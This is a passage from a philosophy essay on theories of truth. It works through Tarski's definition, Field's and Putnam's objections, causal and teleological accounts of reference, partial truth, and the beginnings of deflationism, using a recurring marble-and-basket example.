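Suppose a language has two names, "m" and "k", two predicates, "B" and "R", a variable, "x", and the words "not", "or" and "every". Its speakers use it to talk only about a marble, a key and a coin, and the coin has no name. A predicate followed by a name or by "x" is a formula. We can make longer formulas by putting "not" or "every x" in front of a formula, or by joining two formulas with "or". For example, "Bm" means that the marble is in the box, and "every x Bx" means that everything is in the box.

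By itself "Bx" is neither true nor false, because "x" doesn't stand for anything in particular. Tarski treated "x" as a temporary name. We can ask whether "Bx" is true when "x" stands for the marble, when it stands for the key, and when it stands for the coin. (A language with more variables needs an object for each of them, so Tarski used sequences of objects.) The definition is:

1. "m" refers to the marble, and "k" refers to the key.
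2. A thing satisfies "B" if and only if it is in the box.
3. A thing satisfies "R" if and only if it is red.
4. A predicate followed by a name or "x" is true, for a given choice of x, if and only if the thing that the name or "x" stands for satisfies the predicate.
5. "not P" is true, for a given choice of x, if and only if P is not true for that choice.
6. "(P or Q)" is true, for a given choice of x, if and only if P is true or Q is true for that choice.
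7. "every x P" is true if and only if P is true for every choice of x.

In a complete sentence, any "x" falls within the scope of an "every x", so it doesn't matter which choice we start with. A sentence is false if it is not true.

The definition gives the right result for "Bm". "Bm" is true if and only if the thing "m" stands for satisfies "B" (clause 4). That thing is the marble (clause 1), and the marble satisfies "B" if and only if it is in the box (clause 2). So "Bm" is true if and only if the marble is in the box, as Convention T requires.

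Now suppose that the marble is red and in the box, the key is grey and on the table, and the coin is silver and in the box. Take this sentence:

(Bk or every x (Bx or not Rx))

It means that either the key is in the box, or each thing is in the box or not red. We can work out whether it is true:

1. "k" refers to the key, which is not in the box, so "Bk" is false.
2. Let "x" stand for the marble. The marble is in the box, so "Bx" is true, and therefore so is "(Bx or not Rx)".
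3. Let "x" stand for the key. "Bx" is false, but the key is not red, so "not Rx" is true, and therefore so is "(Bx or not Rx)".
4. Let "x" stand for the coin. The coin is in the box, so "(Bx or not Rx)" is true again.
5. "(Bx or not Rx)" is true for all three choices, so "every x (Bx or not Rx)" is true.
6. One half of the original sentence is true, so the whole sentence is true.

If Anne moves the marble to the basket, "(Bx or not Rx)" becomes false when "x" stands for the marble, because the marble is red and no longer in the box. That makes the "every" sentence false, and the whole sentence false with it. The coin shows why Tarski needed satisfaction as well as truth. We can't explain "every x Bx" as meaning that "Bm" and "Bk" are both true, because neither "m" nor "k" names the coin, so both could be true while the coin was on the floor.

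### What the definition needs from the world

Clauses 1 to 3 connect words with marbles, keys and places. The clauses for "not" and "or" only define the truth of longer formulas in terms of the truth of shorter ones. So "not Bk" is true because the key doesn't satisfy "B", and it doesn't need to match a negative fact. The clause for "every" also depends on the world, because it depends on what things there are. A believer in Russell's general facts can still ask what makes it true that there are only three things, but the definition of truth doesn't need to include an answer.

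The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts theories like Russell's, on which a truth corresponds to a fact, with older theories on which a predicate corresponds to an object. Plato's account of "Theaetetus sits" is of the older kind, and it couldn't handle compound sentences like "If it is day it is light". Tarski's clauses can, because we can apply them repeatedly to sentences of any length. They also avoid Davidson's argument that there is only one fact, since they don't mention facts.

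To avoid a contradiction, Tarski defined truth for one language in another, richer language, and kept the word "true" out of the first. Suppose our small language had its own word for "true", and "L" named the sentence "L is not true". By the adequacy condition, "L is not true" is true if and only if L is not true. But L is that sentence, so L is true if and only if it isn't. Because the definition has to be given in a richer language, nobody can use this method to define truth in English for the whole of English.

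### Whether this is correspondence

Tarski sometimes suggested that his definition of truth was a kind of correspondence theory, and that it captured Aristotle's idea that it is true to say of what is that it is. Deflationists can accept Aristotle's words too, so this does little to show that the definition is a correspondence theory. In *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972), the American philosopher Hartry Field quotes Karl Popper, who wrote that because of Tarski "I no longer hesitate to speak of 'truth' and 'falsity'". Popper saw the definition as a revival of the correspondence theory, and so did Davidson in 1969.

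There is good reason to agree with them. Reference relates a name to a thing, and satisfaction relates a thing to a predicate, so a sentence's truth depends on relations between words and the world. But whole sentences don't correspond to anything in particular. A true sentence is true for every choice of x and a false one for none, so only the words in a sentence connect it to the particular things that make it true.

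Putnam thought that Tarski's definition was no help to philosophers. He said it "fails as badly as it is possible for an account to fail", a verdict that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls rather drastic. He objected that the property Tarski defined doesn't depend on how people use their words. Suppose the speakers of our small language had used "m" for the coin. "Bm" would then have been true if and only if the coin was in the box. But our definition links "m" to the marble, so whether "Bm" had the property we defined would still have depended on where the marble was.

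Tarski's defenders can answer that people who used "m" for the coin would be speaking a different language, which needs a different definition. That is fair, but it doesn't explain what determines which of these languages people are speaking. Pruss (2009) makes the related point that to write the right clauses for a new language, we must already understand what it is for a predicate to apply to something, and Tarski's definitions for other languages don't explain that.

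### Field and the list of valences

Field argued that Tarski had reduced truth to reference and satisfaction but had not explained either of them. The definition could say that "m" refers to whatever its users refer to by it, and that a thing satisfies "B" if "B" applies to it. It would then explain the truth of sentences by what their words refer to and apply to, and leave these relations for another theory to explain. Tarski instead translated each word into the language of the definition, as clauses 1 to 3 do. This removes words like "refers" from the final definition, but only by replacing them with a list of what each word refers to or applies to.

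Tarski wanted to remove them because he hoped to reconcile the notion of truth with physicalism, which Field understands as the view that all facts, including chemical, biological and psychological ones, can be explained in physical terms. For example, if one of a woman's sons inherited haemophilia from her and the other did not, a physicalist expects to find a physical difference between the egg cells they came from. Saying that one egg had the haemophilia gene isn't enough unless someone can eventually explain what having the gene consists in.

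Field compares Tarski's list to one that a nineteenth-century chemist could have written. The valence of an element is a number that represents how it combines with other elements. A chemist could have defined it like this:

E has valence n if and only if n is +1 and E is potassium, or n is −2 and E is sulphur, or ...

A list of every element's valence would have given the right number in every case. But it wouldn't have explained why potassium has a valence of +1, so it wouldn't have shown that valence was compatible with physicalism. Scientists showed this early in the twentieth century by tracing valence to the structure of atoms. If every attempt to explain valence physically had failed, Field thinks scientists would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism, even with the list.

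Tarski's account of reference for German names is a list of the same sort:

N refers to a if and only if N is "Frankreich" and a is France, or ... or N is "Deutschland" and a is Germany.

Field adds that the same method could make witchcraft respectable. As long as witches had cast only a finite number of spells, we could define "cast a spell on" by listing each witch with her victim, without using any words from the theory of witchcraft. Tarski may have understood physicalism less strictly, as requiring only that we define semantic words without using other semantic words. A list of names and what they refer to meets that standard, but it doesn't explain what connects the word "Deutschland" with Germany.

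Field didn't think Tarski's work was trivial. Chemists also assign valences to groups of atoms, and a group's valence depends on the elements in it and how they are joined. A rule for calculating it would be informative even if nobody could yet explain the valences of the elements. Tarski's clauses for "not", "or" and "every" are informative in the same way. Field points out that Tarski's theory is logically equivalent to the version that leaves reference and satisfaction unexplained, combined with the lists. If the lists are of no interest, everything interesting in the theory is already in the version without them.

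Field's version also has practical advantages. If the speakers of our small language give the coin a name, we have to add it to Tarski's list, but Field's general clause about names already covers it. A simple list also can't handle "It is mine", because Anne and Sally can use that sentence to make different statements. Field's version can, because we can apply it to each occasion separately. For example, someone who says "John is sick" says something true if "sick", as they use it, applies to the person they are referring to as "John".

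Field wanted to add a physical account of reference. Saul Kripke and others had recently proposed that a name refers to a person partly because of a causal chain. People who knew Cicero used his name, others learned it from them, and eventually it reached us. Similarly, most people learned the word "muon" from physicists, who had detected the effects of muons. Field doubted that causes could fully explain reference but thought they made an explanation look possible. Philosophers still disagree about whether any such account succeeds. Combined with such an account, Tarski's clauses would clearly amount to a correspondence theory. Field didn't use the word "correspondence" in 1972, but *Quine and the Correspondence Theory* (1974) describes a correspondence theory as one that explains truth through relations such as reference.

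Field expected Quine to object that the equivalence schema already makes "true" perfectly clear, and that anyone who asks for more is trying to attach our thoughts to reality from the outside. This resembles the old complaint that nobody can compare a thought with the world. Field answered that the demand for more comes from within our scientific worldview, in which a non-physical connection between words and things would be very surprising. The word "gene" was clear long before anyone could explain genes chemically, but this didn't show that genes were compatible with physicalism.

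This is a good answer to the charge of trying to step outside our thoughts, but it assumes that truth and reference are worth keeping. Physicalists don't look for the physical basis of reincarnation, because they don't believe in it. Field thought that the notion of truth is worth keeping because it lets us learn from other people. Suppose a friend who has just been to Alabama reports a foot of snow there. We would have thought this very unlikely, but the friend can recognize snow and has no reason to lie, so we conclude that the report is probably true, and therefore that there was snow in Alabama. This doesn't show that truth has to be a physical relation, and Koons (2003) reports that Field later withdrew the demand for a physical reduction because he had come to think that truth and reference play no causal or explanatory role.

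### What Newton meant by "mass"

Tarski's clauses assume that each name stands for one thing and that each predicate definitely applies or fails to apply to any given thing. Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives an example where this seems wrong. Before Newton, physicists didn't distinguish mass from weight. The two are almost exactly proportional on the earth's surface, so the way people used "heavier than" did little to determine which one they meant. But a 3 kg stone on the moon has more mass than a 1 kg stone on the earth and weighs about half as much. Field concludes that there is no fact about which stone is heavier in the old sense of the word.

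In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), Field had argued that Newton's word "mass" has the same problem. Einstein's theory of relativity has two quantities that "mass" might refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* explains that an object's rest mass is its mass as measured by an observer who is not moving relative to it, while its relativistic mass is what an observer moving relative to it measures. If the relative speed is v and the speed of light is c, then:

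relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

At the speed at which the earth orbits the sun, about 30 km per second, the two differ by only about five millionths of a gram for every kilogram. Newton therefore had no reason to distinguish them, and believed both of these things:

- A body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity.
- A body's mass is the same however fast the body is moving.

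According to relativity, the claim about momentum is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass, and the reverse holds for the claim that mass doesn't change with speed.

As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, Field proposed that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball" is true when both balls are lying on the ground, because the cannonball has more of each kind of mass. If the word had referred to nothing, Newton would have said nothing true when he said that one body had more mass than another, which is hard to believe.

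Each of Newton's two beliefs is true on one interpretation and false on the other, so neither is simply true or simply false. But if we join them with "and", the result is false on both interpretations. An "and" sentence can therefore be simply false even though neither half is, which the usual rule for "and" doesn't allow. So we have to apply Tarski's clauses separately for each interpretation and compare the results only at the end.

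Field's proposal also bears on a dispute about scientific progress. *Meaning spaces* describes Thomas Kuhn's argument that words like "mass" changed their reference between Newton and Einstein, so that Newton's laws are not really a special case of Einstein's. On Field's view, the change was only partial, and we can still ask which of Newton's sentences were true. In *Simultaneity in Newtonian Mechanics and Special Relativity*, Friedman uses Field's approach to separate reference from meaning. Even if "simultaneous" changed its meaning when physicists adopted relativity, the truth of sentences containing it would not have changed as long as its reference stayed the same.

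Rivadulla (2004) thinks that the reference of "mass" did not change. On this view, mass is a single property of a body that doesn't depend on its motion, so Newton was already referring to rest mass. Newton's claim about momentum is then false, since a body moving at six-tenths of the speed of light has a quarter more momentum than his formula gives. That may be acceptable, because Newton had never observed anything heavy moving nearly so fast and could easily have been wrong about it. Field would have to show that Newton's use of "mass" gives us no more reason to attribute this mistake to him than the mistake of thinking that mass stays the same. The case of "heavier than" is harder to explain away, because people used the phrase to compare both how hard things were to lift and how hard they were to push.

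## What makes a thought about one thing rather than another: the debate since 1977

Tarski's clauses explain the truth of a sentence by what its words refer to, and Field asked for an account of what makes a word refer to one thing rather than another. Such an account is hard to give because words and thoughts stand in countless relations to things, and a great many of these relations fit the pattern of a person's beliefs equally well. A correspondence theorist has to say which of them counts as reference. The current debate began with Hilary Putnam's *Realism and Reason* (1977), but a mathematician had found an early form of the difficulty half a century before.

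### Sharing a structure is too easy

In 1927 Russell argued that all we can know about the world beyond our perceptions is its structure. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when a matching relation holds between their partners in the other. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gave the example of a group of people, which we can map by drawing a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. Knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line, but the people and the dots share a structure. This kind of likeness seemed to answer Berkeley.

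Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure you like, as long as it has the right number of members. Take a map with three marks, for a school, a church and a station, and an arrow from each mark to the next. Now take any three objects, such as the marble, the moon and Charles I's hat. They form 3 × 3 = 9 ordered pairs, if we include pairs of a thing with itself. Logicians often treat a relation as simply the set of pairs it holds between. Each of the nine pairs can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁹ = 512 two-place relations among the three objects, and all of them exist whatever the objects are like. One of them consists of just two pairs:

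(the marble, the moon), (the moon, the hat)

If we pair the school mark with the marble, the church mark with the moon and the station mark with the hat, the map matches perfectly.

The map also matches the town however the town is laid out. Even if the church is really beyond the station, some set of pairs still leads from the school to the church to the station. So if a map were accurate whenever its marks shared a structure with some places under some relation, no map with the right number of marks could be wrong. If the same condition were enough to make thoughts true, Sally would not be wrong about her marble.

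According to Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2003), Russell wrote to Newman and admitted his mistake. An obvious repair, which Newman had already considered, is to count only real relations, such as being the next building along the road, and ignore arbitrary sets of pairs. Newman called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between. But he thought Russell couldn't use the distinction, because someone who knows only structure knows exactly the same about real relations as about fictitious ones.

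Votsis thinks structural knowledge is still worth having. If you count 133 objects in one heap and 123 in another, arithmetic guarantees that the total is 256, but you still learn something about the heaps from it. This reply seems fair if we discover the structure of a particular relation, but less so if we learn only that some relation or other has that structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, draws a similar distinction between two readings of Russell. On one, all we know is roughly how many things there are, while on the other we know the structure of the relations that objects actually stand in, which is a great deal.

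Correspondence theorists need the second reading, and they can adopt it because they never claimed to know only structure. But they must then explain what makes a thought about one relation rather than any of the other 511. Researchers who compare the inner states of artificial neural networks face the same question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that these researchers' measurements can show that two networks have a similar structure, but not why a given state represents one thing rather than another, or when it is in error.

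### Putnam's reshuffled names

One of Putnam's arguments, from a book of 1981, is about names. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, compares it to laying out everything in the world, putting labels on it all, and then shuffling the things around underneath the labels. Suppose a language has names for the marble, the basket and the box, and the word "in". We can reassign the names by moving each of them one place round a cycle, from the marble to the basket to the box and back to the marble:

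| Expression | Usual scheme | Reshuffled scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "the marble" | the marble | the basket |
| "the basket" | the basket | the box |
| "the box" | the box | the marble |
| "x is in y" | x is inside y | the thing before x in the cycle is inside the thing before y |

Anne has put the marble in the box, so "The marble is in the box" is true on the usual scheme. On the reshuffled scheme, the sentence is about the basket and the marble. In the cycle, the marble comes just before the basket, and the box comes just before the marble. So the sentence is still true if and only if the marble is inside the box. Sally's sentence, "The marble is in the basket", is now about the basket and the box. It is true if and only if the marble is inside the basket, so it is false on both schemes.

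The three names and "in" make nine sentences of this kind, and all nine keep their truth values. So do longer sentences containing "not", "or" and "every", because Tarski's clauses determine their truth from that of shorter sentences and both schemes cover the same three things. The two schemes still agree if Anne moves the marble again. So we can't tell whether "the marble" refers to the marble or the basket from which sentences are true, or from which would be true if the marble were somewhere else. With ten named things, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the names, and we can reinterpret the other words to fit any of them.

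The schemes can disagree about situations in which some things don't exist. If nobody had ever made the basket, "the marble" would refer to nothing on the reshuffled scheme, although the marble could still be in the box. Button describes how Vann McGee builds on this by requiring a name to refer to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists, and to nothing in the others. This rules out many reshufflings, but not those that only swap things that exist in exactly the same situations.

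So far the argument does little to undermine the difference between truth and falsehood, because Anne is right and Sally is wrong on either scheme. We could treat "the marble" as Field treated Newton's word "mass", and call a sentence true if it is true on every acceptable scheme. But we would lose the idea that Sally's belief is about her marble in particular, which is hard to give up.

Putnam's second argument is more threatening. If every scheme is acceptable, we can pick one that makes Sally right. Suppose "the basket" refers to the box, "the box" refers to the basket, and every other word keeps its usual meaning. When Sally says that the marble is in the basket and the box is empty, she then means that the marble is in the box and the basket is empty, which is true. Putnam applied the same idea to scientific theories. Logicians have proved that for any consistent theory in an ordinary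 formal language, there is a scheme on which the whole theory is true of the natural numbers. We can then replace the numbers with other things, if there are enough of them. A theory that passes every test anyone could devise is presumably consistent, so some scheme makes it true. Anyone who thinks that even such a theory might be false has to explain why that scheme is the wrong one.

As Button stresses, Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that we can't talk about marbles. He blamed that conclusion on a kind of realism which holds that the world is independent of our minds, that truth is correspondence, and that even an ideal theory could be false.

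### Just more theory

The natural reply is that "marble" refers to marbles because people learned the word by seeing and handling them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incoherence of Metaphysical Realism*, causes had once played this role for Putnam too, but he came to regard causation as just another relation. He answered the reply like this:

1. Suppose we add to our beliefs the sentence "'The marble' refers to the thing that causes people to say 'the marble'".
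2. The words "refers" and "causes" in this sentence need interpreting too.
3. We can reshuffle what they apply to, as we did with "in".
4. The new sentence is then true on the reshuffled scheme as well.
5. So adding it doesn't rule that scheme out.

Putnam called such additions "just more theory". In *Einleitung*, the introduction to a German selection of Putnam's essays, Müller (1993) explains that any theory meant to fix the right interpretation would itself have several interpretations, and so on without end. The realist could then only postulate a "metaphysical glue" that attaches words to things by magic.

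David Lewis and many others thought Putnam had misunderstood the causal theory here. On that theory, a word refers to what actually stands in the causal relation to it, not to whatever makes a certain sentence about causes true. A nail holds a road sign to its post whatever anyone means by "nail". If Putnam's answer worked, it would also stop us from explaining why the sign stays up.

Putnam can still ask why the causal relation, rather than some other relation, should determine what a thought is about. One reason is that it helps explain what people do. When Sally sees the marble and wants it, she reaches for it. If we said she was thinking of the basket, we would need another explanation for why she reaches for the marble.

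### Causes and mistakes

A causal theory must also allow for error, and it handles one kind of error well. In 1911 the physicist Niels Bohr had a partly wrong theory of electrons. If "electron" had meant whatever fitted his theory, he would have been talking about nothing. Müller reports Putnam's earlier proposal that Bohr was talking about electrons, and so could have false beliefs about them, because his use of the word was causally linked to the situations in which people introduced it.

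*Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* objects that the sun helped cause even Ptolemy's false beliefs about how it moves, and that causes can't be correct or incorrect. The essay adds that we would need a direct view of the world, which nobody has, to separate the causal links that lead to accurate beliefs from those that don't.

But causes need only explain what a belief is about. The sun's effects on Ptolemy explain why his belief was about the sun, and whether it was correct depends on how the sun moves. He was mistaken because he ascribed to the sun a motion it didn't have, not because anything was wrong with the causal connection. Someone who says "Theaetetus flies" similarly ascribes flying to a real man. This account of Ptolemy's mistake doesn't require us to have a direct view of the sun.

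The objection is more serious for words like "marble", which apply to many things. Suppose that in dim light Sally takes a grape for a marble. If "marble" applies to whatever causes people to think "marble", it applies to grapes in dim light, and she has made no mistake. Fodor's point about cows and horses holds here too, since grapes make people think "marble" only because marbles do. If marbles didn't have this effect, grapes wouldn't either, but marbles would still have it if grapes didn't.

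That seems right about grapes, but marbles affect Sally only through the light they reflect into her eyes. Perhaps both marbles and grapes make her think "marble" only because a certain pattern of light does. By Fodor's test, her thought would then be about the light, and again she would not be wrong. A defender can point out that marbles produce many patterns from different angles, and that Sally can also recognize one by touch, so no single pattern is essential. This helps, but whether she is wrong about the grape then depends on delicate claims about what would have caused what.

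Button mentions two further limits of causal theories. Numbers don't seem to cause anything, so a causal theory can't rule out reshuffling which numbers our numerals refer to. It is also hard to say which causal connections are appropriate. The lamp in the room helps cause Sally's belief that there is a marble in front of her, but the belief isn't about the lamp.

### Properties that are easier to mean

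Lewis thought that what a thought is about depends partly on which things in the world are really alike. Round things really are alike, but things that are either marbles, moons or hats share no such likeness. He proposed that some properties and relations are more eligible to be meant than others because they mark real similarities. Being inside something is much more eligible than the relation we assigned to "in" on the reshuffled scheme, which depends on an arbitrary cycle. Lewis could therefore distinguish real from fictitious relations, which Newman had argued Russell could not do.

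On Lewis's account, a good interpretation also makes people's beliefs largely reasonable and true. Sally can still be wrong, because the interpretation that is best overall may make some of her beliefs false. If we swapped the meanings of "the basket" and "the box", she would be right about the marble. But she also believes that the basket is woven and the box is wooden, and the swap would make those beliefs false unless we also gave "woven" and "wooden" strange meanings. It is simpler to keep the usual meanings and accept that she is wrong about the marble.

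The answer is less clear when someone is wrong about a great deal at once. In *Teleosemantics!*, an essay for an online forum, Abram Demski imagines a blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes they are in London. Their detailed picture of their surroundings may be entirely wrong. If we take the picture to be about whatever it fits best, we may decide it is about London and miss the mistake. One could reply that years of mostly accurate beliefs about their surroundings fix what the person means, but Demski doubts that these must always outweigh the mistaken ones. Demski also dislikes making the meaning of each belief depend on all the others. If someone writes a love letter on a map, the letter shouldn't change what the map's streets stand for.

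Button finds it mysterious how anyone could determine how eligible a property is, and sees no guarantee that one interpretation will be best. There might be two sets of eligible properties, either of which could describe the whole world. Newton's "mass" may be a small example, since rest mass and relativistic mass are both legitimate physical quantities. But a few such ties are tolerable, because Lewis's idea would still rule out the millions of schemes that nobody takes seriously, provided we can make sense of some properties being more eligible than others.

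### What a thought is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which what a mental state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. "Function" has its biological sense here, as in "a function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin." Most defenders take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, selected it for.

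Ruth Millikan, one of the first to develop such a theory, gives the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn each other. A slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms. Other beavers dive for cover when they hear one, and this helps them only if there is danger. Beavers still do this because of the times it helped.

Fred Dretske started from the information that a state carries. Suppose a state in an animal's brain tends to occur when food is near, and because it does, learning gives it control over the animal's movements. The state then has the function of indicating food. It can fail to perform that function, as a fuel gauge does when it sticks at "full".

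On both accounts, error is a failure to match what the function requires. This supplies the distinction between correct and incorrect that causation seemed to lack. Selection is a causal process, yet it explains why a heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood.

Requiring that a system use the match between two structures can also help with Newman's objection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses theories on which an inner structure represents an outer one only if the system exploits the match between them. Someone who walks to the station with a map relies on the marks being in the same order as the buildings along the road, not on an arbitrary pairing of marks with buildings. If the church is in the wrong place on the map, they are relying on a match that isn't there, and they may get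 lost.

Demski holds that a symbol means whatever something has optimized it to reflect accurately. The optimizer could be evolution or a person choosing their words. This explains why a map is about a town and the town is not about the map, although each carries information about the other. Changing either one could make them match better, but the mapmaker changes the map to fit the town.

Information alone can't settle what a belief means. Suppose the marble is equally likely to be in the box or the basket, and Anne always believes correctly where it is. Learning what she believes then gives you one bit of information about the marble, and learning where the marble is gives you one bit about her belief. But if Anne were always wrong, her belief would carry the same amount of information, because you could work out where the marble was by assuming the opposite. Demski therefore measures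 fit relative to an "intended correspondence". This gets Anne's case right but leaves open what makes a correspondence the intended one. We also risk going in a circle if we explain what a belief means by what it is supposed to reflect *accurately*, and then explain accuracy by what the belief means. Millikan and Dretske try to avoid the circle by appealing to past successes and to what a state used to indicate.

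Functions can be indeterminate too. Frogs snap at small dark things that move, which in the wild are usually flies. The frog's evolutionary history fits three descriptions of what its visual system was selected to detect: flies, food, or small dark moving things. If an experimenter flicks an inedible pellet past a frog and it snaps, the frog has made a mistake according to the first two descriptions but not the third.

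Another objection concerns creatures with no history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact double of Sally, who walks to the basket and looks surprised when it is empty. Nothing has selected or optimized the double's brain states, so on these theories she has no belief about a marble, and therefore no false one. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, from the same forum as Demski's essay, discusses the suggestion that we can usefully describe such a creature *as if* something had optimized its thoughts. But then meaning would no longer consist in a history of optimization. Defenders can also accept that the double has no beliefs at first. That is odd, but such doubles don't occur, and our intuitions about them may be unreliable.

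### Likeness comes in degrees

Likeness comes in degrees, as a map can be more or less like a town, but Sally's belief is simply false. If correspondence is a kind of likeness, it is not obvious how it could make beliefs simply true or false.

We could also let truth have degrees. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, scores quantitative claims from 0 to 1, depending on how far the asserted value is from the value the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence puts the marble's mass at 20 g, and a claim loses a tenth of a point for every gram of error. "The marble has a mass of 19 g" then scores 0.9, and "The marble has a mass of 12 g" scores 0.2. If a claim lost only a hundredth of a point per gram, the scores would be 0.99 and 0.92. Romero accepts that no single scale is correct for all purposes.

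For several claims joined by "and", Romero takes the average. An earlier rule averaged two claims at a time, which made the result depend on where the brackets went. If p and q score 1 and r scores 0:

- (p and q) and r scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.
- p and (q and r) scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

These two sentences are logically equivalent, so they should get the same score. Averaging over all three claims at once gives 2/3 in both cases.

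An average can conceal an important mistake. Suppose Sally believes that the basket is covered, that it is where she left it, and that the marble is in it. If only the last belief is wrong, her beliefs score 2/3, but she still won't find her marble. Romero allows us to give relevant claims more weight. If only the marble's location matters, her score drops to 0. But the score then depends partly on what we want to know, while her belief about the marble is false regardless of what we want to know.

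Romero distinguishes partial truth from probability, since we can be certain that a claim is slightly wrong, and from vagueness, since a precise claim can also be slightly wrong. He keeps the classical rules for "not", "and" and "or". I think his scores are best understood as measuring how close a claim comes to the facts, alongside ordinary truth and not in place of it. By the equivalence schema, the proposition that the marble has a mass of exactly 19 g is true if and only if the marble has a mass of exactly 19 g, so it is not true if the mass is merely close to 19 g.

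No fixed threshold of likeness to reality can determine whether a thought is true, because how close a thought has to come depends on which thought it is. If a marble has a mass of 19.9 g, it is false that its mass is exactly 20 g but true that it is about 20 g. So degrees of likeness can give us all-or-nothing truth only once something else has settled the thought's truth condition.

### A problem for every theory of meaning

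The failure of all these accounts of representation would be a problem for correspondence theories only if some rival theory of truth could do without such an account. On a coherence theory, Sally's belief conflicts with Anne's only because both are about the same marble, and because of what each ascribes to it. A pragmatist who asks whether Sally's belief works has to know what would count as acting on it, which also depends on what the belief is about. Deflationists hold that the thought that the marble is in the basket is true if and only if the marble is in the basket, but this applies to Sally's thought only if she is thinking that the marble is in the basket.

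Truthmaker theory doesn't solve the problem either. Button shows that we can reassign truthmakers to sentences as easily as objects to names, and can even assign the same object to every true sentence. A truthmaker theorist can object that a truthmaker has to guarantee the truth of its sentence, but what it has to guarantee depends on what the sentence means.

The problem would remain even if nobody had ever used the word "true", because we could still ask why Sally is looking for her marble and not for the moon. It is therefore a problem about meaning in general, and most people who raise it against correspondence theories believe that thoughts have meanings.

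The problem is still more pressing for correspondence theorists than for some of their rivals. They hold that a thought's truth consists in its relation to reality, so they need that relation to be describable in other terms. Putnam came to think that we can talk about reference only from within a theory, where, as Müller explains, how we use a word and what it refers to go together. Within such a theory, it is trivial that "marble" refers to marbles. A correspondence theorist could say the same and refuse to explain reference any further, but their view would then be hard to distinguish from deflationism.

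## Separating true from false without correspondence: deflationism and its critics

A deflationist can explain why Anne is right about the marble and Sally is wrong without mentioning correspondence:

1. Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, and Anne believes that it is in the box.
2. The proposition that the marble is in the basket is true if the marble is in the basket, and false if it isn't.
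3. The proposition that the marble is in the box is true if the marble is in the box, and false if it isn't.
4. The marble is in the box and not in the basket.
5. So what Sally believes is false, and what Anne believes is true.

Lines 2 and 3 come from the equivalence schema and a matching schema for falsehood, and line 4 is about a marble. Line 1 involves a relation between people and what they believe. That relation needs explaining, but deflationists leave it to the theory of belief. They think that once we know what Sally believes and where the marble is, a theory of truth has nothing left to explain.

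The schema for falsehood also causes some trouble. Suppose that "Pegasus flies" is neither true nor false, because there is no Pegasus. Since it isn't true, the schema for truth implies that Pegasus doesn't fly. Since it isn't false, the schema for falsehood implies that it is not the case that Pegasus doesn't fly, which contradicts the first conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to avoid this, including a change in the rules of logic. A deflationist could also agree with Ockham that the sentence is false, or hold that it expresses no proposition, so that the schemas don't apply to it.

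### From Ramsey to Field

In 1927 Frank Ramsey held that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means only that Caesar was murdered, and "It is false that Caesar was murdered" means only that he wasn't. Philosophers call this the redundancy theory. Ramsey saw that it is harder to apply to "He is always right", which contains no smaller sentence to assert instead. He suggested rephrasing it as "For all p, if he asserts p, then p". Since this isn't ordinary English, Ramsey concluded that we need "true" only to make such sentences grammatical, and that the word adds nothing to what we say.

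W. V. Quine, who didn't believe in propositions, applied the idea to sentences. Putting quotation marks around "Snow is white" gives us a name for the sentence, and adding "is true" cancels the quotation marks, so we are talking about snow again. "By calling the sentence true, we call snow white," Quine wrote in 1970. This view is called disquotationalism.

Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap proposed in 1975 that "That is true" stands in for a sentence, much as "she" stands in for a name. On their view, if Anne says that the marble is in the box and Sally replies "That's true", Sally asserts that the marble is in the box without describing Anne's statement. But we reason with "true" as if it described statements. For example, if what Anne said is true, and what Anne said is what Sally denied, then what Sally denied is true. This inference is easy to understand if "true" applies to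 what Anne said, and harder if it is only part of a stand-in for a sentence.

Horwich, whose book first appeared in 1990, thought the redundancy theory was unpopular because nobody had made a full case for it. His own version, minimalism, differs from Ramsey's in allowing that truth is a property of propositions. The theory consists of the instances of the equivalence schema, one for each proposition, apart from those that lead to paradox. Nothing deeper explains these instances, and together they are supposed to explain everything we do with the word "true".

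In 1994 Hartry Field, who had once demanded a physical account of reference, defended a disquotational view. He applied "true" to sentences as a particular person understands them. For Anne, "'The marble is in the box' is true" and "The marble is in the box" have the same content. This answers the objection that a sentence's truth also depends on what its words mean, because Anne's understanding already fixes their meaning. But taken strictly, the view implies that Anne can't call a sentence true if it is in a language she doesn't understand, which is awkward because people do believe that newspapers in languages they can't read contain truths.

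Deflationists who accept that truth is a property usually say that it is not a "substantive" one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two truths, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. Venezuela's political history explains the first, and the physics of the solar system explains the second. The two have no common explanation, whereas any two mammals are mammals because they descend from the same family of creatures. A correspondence theorist will answer that the two truths have something in common, because in each case things are as the proposition represents them. Deflationists accept that description but regard it as another way of saying that the proposition is true.

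### What the word "true" is for

If "true" added nothing, it would be odd for every philosopher and most four-year-olds to have the word. Deflationists answer that we need it to generalise. Suppose Sally trusts Anne completely. We could try to say what she believes without using "true":

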